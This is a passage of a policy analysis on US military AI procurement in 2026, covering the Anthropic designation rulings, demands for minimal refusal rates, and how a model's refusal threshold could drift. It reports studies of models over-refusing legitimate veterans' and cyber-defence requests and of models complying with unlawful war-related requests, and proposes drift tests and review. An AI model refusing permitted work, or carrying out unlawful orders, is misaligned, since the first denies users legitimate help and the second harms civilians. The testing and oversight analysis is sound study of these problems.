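The memorandum doesn't mention models that refuse orders. It requires AI to operate within the law and keeps commanders accountable for civil liberties and constitutional protections. It defines the chain of command as people exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a model that refused only unlawful orders would fit that definition. But agencies must also buy AI that is "steerable", meaning someone can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. A buyer with that ability could make a model refuse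 more or less often without asking its developer. Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems respect the chain of command.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's references to rights and privacy "lip service". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told suppliers that the policy would probably become contract requirements, which would give it more force than its general language suggests.

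### Two courts reach different answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under the older statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government intended to appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported that nothing further had happened in the case by mid-October.

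On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered Anthropic to have manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, even though the company had no hostile motive. The majority also found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

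Refusals played a larger part in this ruling. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court considered this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. Other suppliers could conclude that a court may count refusals against them even after they have resolved them.

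The courts also differed in how they treated a conversation in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the appeals ruling as saying the conversation caused "alarm", including doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software "stop working". Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. She also noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

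Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Contractors have to keep Claude out of the defence work covered by the designation until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

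### Denials that need a signature

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of equipment for stopping small drones. ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the counter-drone task force. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

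Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections changed who handles legal reviews but kept the duty to report denials. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Vincent mentions a similar duty to explain approvals.

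The memorandum governs approvals by human officials, not refusals by AI. It is relevant because it creates, on purpose, the imbalance that premise 4 describes. Suppose that a wrong approval costs an official 10 and a wrong denial costs 1. Using the earlier formula, she should deny a request when the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1/11, or 9%. If every denial also costs her 1 in paperwork and scrutiny, she should deny it only when

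10*p* > (1 − *p*) + 1,

which is when *p* exceeds 2/11, or 18%. If approvals required the same paperwork, the extra costs would cancel out and her threshold would return to 9%.

Hegseth may have good reason to want a higher threshold here. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March, and slow approval of defences could lead to more deaths. The same threshold would be harder to justify for attacks on people and buildings.

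### Contract limits and a model's own refusals

The American demands target three different obstacles to using a model.

| What can stop a use | Example | What officials have sought |
|---|---|---|
| **A contract term** | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | "Any lawful use" wording in every contract |
| **The supplier's control of the software** | Shutting off access, or changing the model without permission | NSPM-11's requirement that no supplier be able to do this |
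| **The model's own refusal** | Claude turning down the CDC's prompts | "Minimal refusal rates" in the OpenAI document, and the draft federal clause |

Removing a contract term does not change how the model behaves. Claude could decline a lawful request even if the commander had the right to use it for every lawful purpose. A model without any usage policy could also refuse unlawful orders.

Anthropic's two bans covered some uses that may well be lawful. If Anthropic had trained Claude to enforce the bans against lawful orders, the resulting refusals would have been wrongful in the sense used here. The argument about drift concerns the refusal threshold, which is separate from such bans.

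"Any lawful use" could still affect the threshold if officials came to treat it as a promise about the model's behaviour. In the first example of 1,000 orders, a system with a 90% threshold refused 20 orders, two of which were lawful. Its developer could guarantee that it never refused a lawful order only by stopping it from refusing at all, and it would then carry out all 52 unlawful orders. The phrase does not indicate how many wrongful refusals a buyer would accept to avoid that outcome.

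The appeals court's ruling weakens the distinction between contract terms and refusals. If training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, officials could also treat a refusal to help with war crimes as a supply-chain risk. No account of the ruling suggests that they have done so, and they would still have to justify the decision. But developers can't rule this out when they decide how cautious to make their next models.

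### The buyers' case

The buyers' first argument is that AI companies lack the authority to make military decisions. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which passes the laws that limit what those forces may do, but they don't elect the executives of an AI company. In a post that MeriTalk quotes, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who criticised the phrase "minimal refusal rates", also told The Intercept that she worried about companies making wartime decisions that are states' responsibility.

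Their second argument is that troops could die if a tool stopped working during an operation. In his memorandum of 2 March justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond.

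Buyers also argue that they can't inspect a model as they would an engine. Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. A model might not refuse until soldiers used it in conditions that testers hadn't thought of. A commander can question a human subordinate who objects to an order, and perhaps persuade them, but may not be able to find out why a model refused.

Finally, the law would still apply if a model's refusals were removed. Commanders could still be liable for unlawful orders, soldiers could still refuse them, and military lawyers could still review targets. If these safeguards work well, a cautious model adds delay but little protection. This argument is less convincing if the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-protection staff have weakened them.

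### The suppliers' and critics' case

Anthropic mainly replies that it could not have switched Claude off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. To change a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box AI.

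This reply addresses the fear that a company might shut down its software during a battle. It only partly addresses the fear that the model will refuse an order because of its training, which can happen without any action by the company. Testing can find many such refusals in advance but can't rule them all out. Buyers who worry about their troops therefore have better reason to worry about the model than about the company.

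Suppliers also claim to know things about their products that buyers don't. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess military operations. An unreliable autonomous weapon could kill American soldiers as well as civilians. Few officials would call it a veto if an explosives manufacturer warned that a product was unstable. This argument supports the ban on autonomous warfare better than the ban on mass surveillance, which rested partly on a view about what the law should allow.

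Critics add that the government had a simple remedy. When Lin first blocked its measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Associated Press, 2026). The government went much further, then kept negotiating with the company it had called an unacceptable threat. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

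Some of the criticism concerns companies other than Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that the government could now designate any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing contract restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether this would include a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told the court the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials support Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argue that the company's position strengthens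 the country's lead in AI.

Both sides often write as if somebody will know whether a use is lawful, but the planners of the strike on the school at Minab worked from a record that listed it as a military site. An "any lawful use" contract would have permitted them to use AI on that target, and so would Anthropic's policy, as long as people made the decision to strike, so only a system that flagged the record as doubtful could have helped.

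### Open policy, with room for drift

Hegseth and Trump announced their demands publicly, signed them and defended them in court. Most of what happened in 2026 was therefore not drift, and the changes to contract terms don't count as normalization of deviance.

Blame for past errors is not the main explanation either. There is no public evidence that soldiers had died because a model refused an order. Officials acted on a refusal they imagined, as Strategic Air Command did if Blair's account of the Minuteman locks is right. They also wanted to adopt AI faster than rival countries, depend less on any single supplier and keep companies out of military decisions. Trump's attack on a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" suggests a political motive too, and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. A government with these motives might demand compliant AI even if both kinds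 of error were equally visible.

The record gives premise 4 some support. Officials signed Anthropic's designation four days after announcing it. The strike on the Minab school happened the day after the announcement, and more than six months later the government had still not published its inquiry. The comparison is rough, because the strike required an investigation while the designation was a choice about a supplier, but the government responded far more quickly to the company's refusal than to the strike.

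Military AI could still start to drift toward compliance as officials and developers carry out the policy. Officials have said they want fewer obstacles, but apparently not how many unlawful orders they would accept AI carrying out in return. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models gives developers frequent chances to adjust refusals, and each reduction would improve results on his measures of use. Developers could therefore make a series of reductions without anyone having decided on the total.

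Too little public evidence exists to show whether other countries' defence ministries want the same thing. A country whose law gives soldiers more protection when they refuse orders, as Germany's does, might write different terms. But if it buys American models, it may get refusal behaviour shaped by American demands.

The dispute makes refusing look more expensive to other suppliers. Anthropic told the appeals court that its designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In the earlier example, each wrongful refusal carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $200 million contract. If the same chance applied to a loss of $2 billion, the company with a large consumer business would raise its preferred threshold from about 2% to about 17%, and the specialist defence company would raise its threshold from 29% to 80%.

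These figures leave out anything a company might gain by refusing. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion, so the exclusion does not seem to have deterred investors. But a company that sells mainly to armed forces could not expect other customers to make up for the loss.

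## How refusal is tested, and how drift could be detected

A procurer that asks for fewer refusals can easily count them, but has no simple way to tell whether the system has also become more willing to carry out unlawful orders. Published tests of language models help only partly, because those closest to military use measure at most one kind of error.

### Tests that measure one error

The most direct test of military refusals is the set of 221 veterans' queries that FitzGerald and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested 31 public models and three military ones. The public models' answer rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1.

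Settings and wording changed these figures greatly. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the queries with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on. Command R+ answered 17.5% of the veterans' queries, but 69.3% of a larger set of variations that other models wrote from those queries. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the queries, probably because of a filter running outside the model. A supplier can change such a filter much more easily than the model itself. A refusal rate therefore describes a model with particular settings, filters and questions.

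The researchers describe all 221 queries as legitimate, so the test contains no unlawful request that a model should refuse. A model that refused nothing would score 100%, the same as an ideal model that refused only unlawful requests. Real models make mistakes, so one cautious enough to refuse most unlawful orders will probably refuse some of these queries too and rank below a model that never refuses.

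FitzGerald and his colleagues at EdgeRunner AI argue that the military models they build should reach zero refusals. They raised the answer rate of one of their own models from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its average performance on other military tasks fell slightly. They would keep many other safety behaviours and remove only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. But a refusal to help with an unlawful strike also prevents a mission, and their test would not show whether a model had lost the ability to refuse in such a case.

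*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending computer networks against professional attackers in a competition. The requests were not chosen to provoke refusals. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or generic help as refusal. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and none about reading activity logs.

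Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised, against 11.6% of requests in which they did not. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the requests that had it, the rate fell to 13.7%. With models like these, a commander who adds that lawyers have approved an order might make a refusal more likely. Every request was again legitimate, so a model that refused nothing would score best. Campbell and colleagues want tests to measure both harmful compliance and mistaken refusal.

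*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models for the opposite error, complying with unlawful requests. Its 322 prompts, based on 161 rules of customary humanitarian law compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross, all asked for a violation. Most of the models refused such requests, but technical language and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. A model that refused everything would get the best score on this test. The violations were also explicit, which unlawful orders often aren't. For example, someone planning the strike on the school at Minab would have asked for help attacking a Revolutionary Guard facility.

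ARMOR 2025, the multiple-choice test by Johns and colleagues, mainly measures knowledge of the rules. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, and none refused more than 1.7% of the questions. DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' queries than any other public model, had the second-highest refusal rate on ARMOR 2025, although it refused only seven questions. Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use the test to check that a model has the restraint lawful conduct requires. But a model can pick the right answer about excessive civilian harm and still help plan an attack that causes it.

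| Study | What the models received | Requests they should refuse | What would score best |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 queries from veterans | None | A model that refuses nothing |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 requests from cyber defenders | None | A model that refuses nothing |
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 requests to violate the law of war | All | A model that refuses everything |
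| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions about military rules | None | A model that knows the rules and always answers |

### What a test of both errors needs

A better test would use pairs of orders that differ only in the fact that makes one of them unlawful. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building listed as an ammunition store. In one version, yesterday's satellite image shows trucks unloading crates. In the other, it shows a playground and a wall between the building and the nearby base. A system that reacts only to words such as "strike" will treat the two orders alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

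Biologists have already built a similar test. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set poses the same task for proteins from a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous source. Another 15 prompts are ones that any model should refuse, but three of the 19 models failed to refuse them. The researchers fixed the wording of the main prompts before testing any model, and gave each of these prompts to each model five times because a model's answers vary.

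Youden's *J*, which was used partly to compare the models, is here roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than earlier versions did, and it was no better at detecting risky prompts. A buyer who tested the new version only on risky prompts could have missed how much worse it had become at telling them from harmless ones.

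*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives separate results for wrongly refusing harmless requests and wrongly answering harmful ones. Beam, a new language model, responded as expected to 97.2% of 144 harmless biology prompts. But it refused only 62.9% of prompts related to catastrophic biological harm and 67.3% of those about legitimate research that others could exploit, which testing on harmless prompts alone would not have shown.

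Legal test orders should also range from openly criminal to doubtful. In the first example of 1,000 orders, a system whose refusal threshold rose from 20% to 50% still refused everything it had rated 90% likely to be unlawful. If a test contains only blatant violations, a system could drift a long way before its score changes.

Testers should report two error rates, one for lawful orders the system refuses and one for unlawful orders it obeys, because a single accuracy figure can improve as the system gets worse. For example, a system that receives 980 lawful orders and 20 unlawful ones a month would be 98% accurate if it obeyed every order.

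| | Lawful orders refused | Unlawful orders carried out | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original threshold** | 5.0% | 20% | 94.7% |
| **Higher threshold** | 2.4% | 40% | 96.8% |
| **Never refuses** | 0% | 100% | 98.0% |

Unlawful orders are so rare in this example that a system that carries out every order makes the most correct decisions. Separate rates for wrongly refusing lawful orders and for carrying out unlawful ones let the procurer see whether a developer has improved the system's judgement, which can lower both rates, or only raised its threshold for refusing. A contract could limit both rates. The Pentagon's draft wording for OpenAI, "minimal refusal rates", covered only refusals.

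The procurer should run the same test after every change and compare the result with the first version it accepted, because a test too small to detect the change from any single update can still detect the total. Suppose the first version carries out 20% of unlawful test orders, and each of ten updates carries out 5% more than the version before. The first update raises the rate to 21%, and the procurer would need about 13,000 unlawful test orders to distinguish that increase from chance by the usual margin of two standard errors. After ten updates the rate is about 33%, and roughly 100 test orders would be enough to distinguish it from the original 20%. Both figures treat the two runs as independent, and reusing the same orders should reduce the numbers somewhat.

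A change to the standing instructions can alter how often a system refuses, even when the model stays the same. Weidener and colleagues tried four other standing instructions on five models, using 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of the three models not made by Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the instruction. The test therefore has to cover the model together with the instructions and filters that soldiers will use. The procurer should also keep the test orders secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the system to pass them.

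### Four ways to detect drift in service

Even a good test before release can't show how a system handles real orders, or how commanders learn to word them, so the procurer also has to collect evidence while the system is in use.

Testers can start by slipping test orders with known answers among the real ones. For instance, they might give a planning system an invented target file, with staff ready to stop the order before it reaches a weapon. Simulation with identical software would be safer for testing the weapon itself. Test orders can reveal wrongful compliance that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the example above, inquiries established 0.4 cases of wrongful compliance per month before the threshold rose and 0.8 afterwards. If testers added 50 unlawful orders a month, the system would carry out about 10 of them before the change and 20 after it, so the procurer would probably notice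 within a month. However, invented orders may be easier to judge than real ones, and a system might learn to recognise them.

Lawyers can also review a random sample of the real orders that the system carried out, to find mistakes that commanders have little reason to report. Random review is slow because most of the orders are lawful. In the first example, a system with a 50% threshold carried out 950 orders, 19 of them unlawful. A random sample of 50 would include one unlawful order on average, while the 50 orders that the system had rated 20% likely to be unlawful would include ten.

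Reviewers should therefore focus on the orders the system rated doubtful, but also check some chosen at random, because a system that relied on the outdated record on the Minab school would have rated that strike among the safest. If a language model gives no probability, reviewers could use its warnings, or a second model's assessment, to find the doubtful orders.

The procurer also needs lawyers to review refusals later, because its record does not distinguish each month's 16 correct refusals from the 49 mistaken ones. The lawyers' findings could change how the developer responds to complaints. In the earlier model of drift, complaints at first raised the threshold by 0.65 percentage points a month, while established errors lowered it by 0.40. If the developer ignored complaints about the 16 correct refusals, the net rise would slow from 0.25 points a month to 0.09 (0.49 − 0.40). If each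 correct refusal also cancelled one complaint about a mistaken refusal, the threshold would fall by 0.07 points a month.

A log of changes to the threshold would deal with the problem that nobody adds them up. Each entry should record what the developer changed, who asked for the change and why, and both error rates before and after it. The log should also show the total change since the first accepted version. For a language model without a numerical threshold, the log can track the error rates on the fixed test instead. Nobody kept such a record of the agreement to silence the altitude alarm at Guam.

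The procurer could then limit the total change since the first version. Suppose a version needs a senior official's approval if it carries out at least 10% more unlawful test orders than the first one did. If each version carries out 5% more than the last, the second update would reach that limit, provided the test was large enough to measure the difference. The official might still approve the change, but could then be asked to defend that decision.

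The Pentagon has a partial precedent for such a log. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test software. People must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. This record would help to trace a fault in code, but it would not show why a model in service had begun to refuse less.

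### Objections to testing and review

Armed forces have good reason to keep the test orders secret, because an enemy who knew which signs made a system hold fire could place them around military targets. But detecting drift doesn't require publishing the orders, as long as somebody outside the programme can see them. FitzGerald and colleagues keep most of their military test sets private and invite any US service member or civil servant to request an audit. An inspector general or a legislative committee could have similar access, and could publish how much the two error rates had changed without revealing any order.

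Secrecy may extend to the rules as well as the tests. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and has not released the document even though it isn't classified. Outside reviewers who couldn't see such rules would struggle to tell whether an order complied with them.

Staffing is a more practical problem. Running a fixed test on a new version of a language model takes little staff time, but legal review takes a lot. If lawyers spent two hours on each of 65 refusals and 100 completed orders a month, they would need 330 hours, or about two full-time posts. A hundred such systems would need about 200 people, as many as worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme before the cuts. But the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size, so a system that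 handles ten times as many orders doesn't need ten times as many random reviews.

Lawyers will also disagree about which orders are lawful. Johns and colleagues removed questions on which their reviewers disagreed, which makes a test easier to score. But disputed orders may be the most useful for detecting drift, because a system's response to them is likely to change before its response to an order to commit a massacre. A panel could sort the test orders into lawful, unlawful and disputed, count errors only in the first two groups, and record how often the system refuses the disputed orders. If that share falls from 60% to 30%, the system has changed, even if lawyers still disagree about those orders.

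*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), another test of language models in military decisions, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from Non-combatant Casualty Value, a concept in US military practice. A numerical limit makes scoring consistent but doesn't settle the disputes, because the harm that the law allows varies with the military advantage of each attack. A commander could also raise the limit, and a system that followed it would carry out more strikes without failing the test.

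The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers also have reasons to fear blame. A military lawyer who upholds a refusal tells a commander that the order was unlawful. A lawyer who finds that a completed strike was unlawful may start a criminal investigation of a colleague. Both findings are more awkward than approving the order, so reviewers could drift towards approval as the system drifts towards compliance.

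Blind review would reduce this pressure. Reviewers would receive a mixture of refused, completed and invented orders, without learning who gave an order, what the system did or what happened as a result. They couldn't favour a particular commander or excuse a strike because it killed nobody. Their answers on the invented orders would show how reliable they were. A reviewer who approved three out of ten plainly unlawful invented orders would need retraining or replacing.

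Reviewers would still know which force employs them, and in a small unit they might recognise the operation. Putting them under a separate command would help. Promising to keep their findings confidential would be unacceptable, because commanders can be criminally liable for failing to punish war crimes they know about. Some of the fear will therefore remain, and the fixed test is valuable partly because its results don't depend on anyone's willingness to accuse a colleague.

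### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on weapons that select or engage targets with some degree of autonomy, already requires some retesting. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the military must collect data on it and test any changes to make sure they have not degraded "critical safety features". The Pentagon's director of operational testing oversees this work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

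Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before entering service. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In urgent cases the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

These rules could catch some drift. Because the senior review compares a modified weapon with what officials originally approved, many small changes could together require a new approval. But the directive doesn't tell anyone to track the combined effect of updates, and a developer could honestly regard each one as too small to matter. A recent order on counter-drone equipment leaves similar room for judgement. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services cannot repeat a safety review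 for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

The directive also addresses weapons that are too reluctant. It says that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It has no comparable passage about weapons that are too obedient. It focuses mainly on the "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. If a commander deliberately orders an attack on civilians and the weapon carries it out, the engagement is intended, so a service could monitor faithfully for unintended engagements and never count this kind of wrongful compliance.

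Many of the systems discussed here probably fall outside the directive, because it excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Its testing rules may never apply to a language model that prepares target files. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit, and recommends that the update address them.

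The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, and no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without telling the public, as it did when it changed its targeting doctrine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon was already setting deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command.
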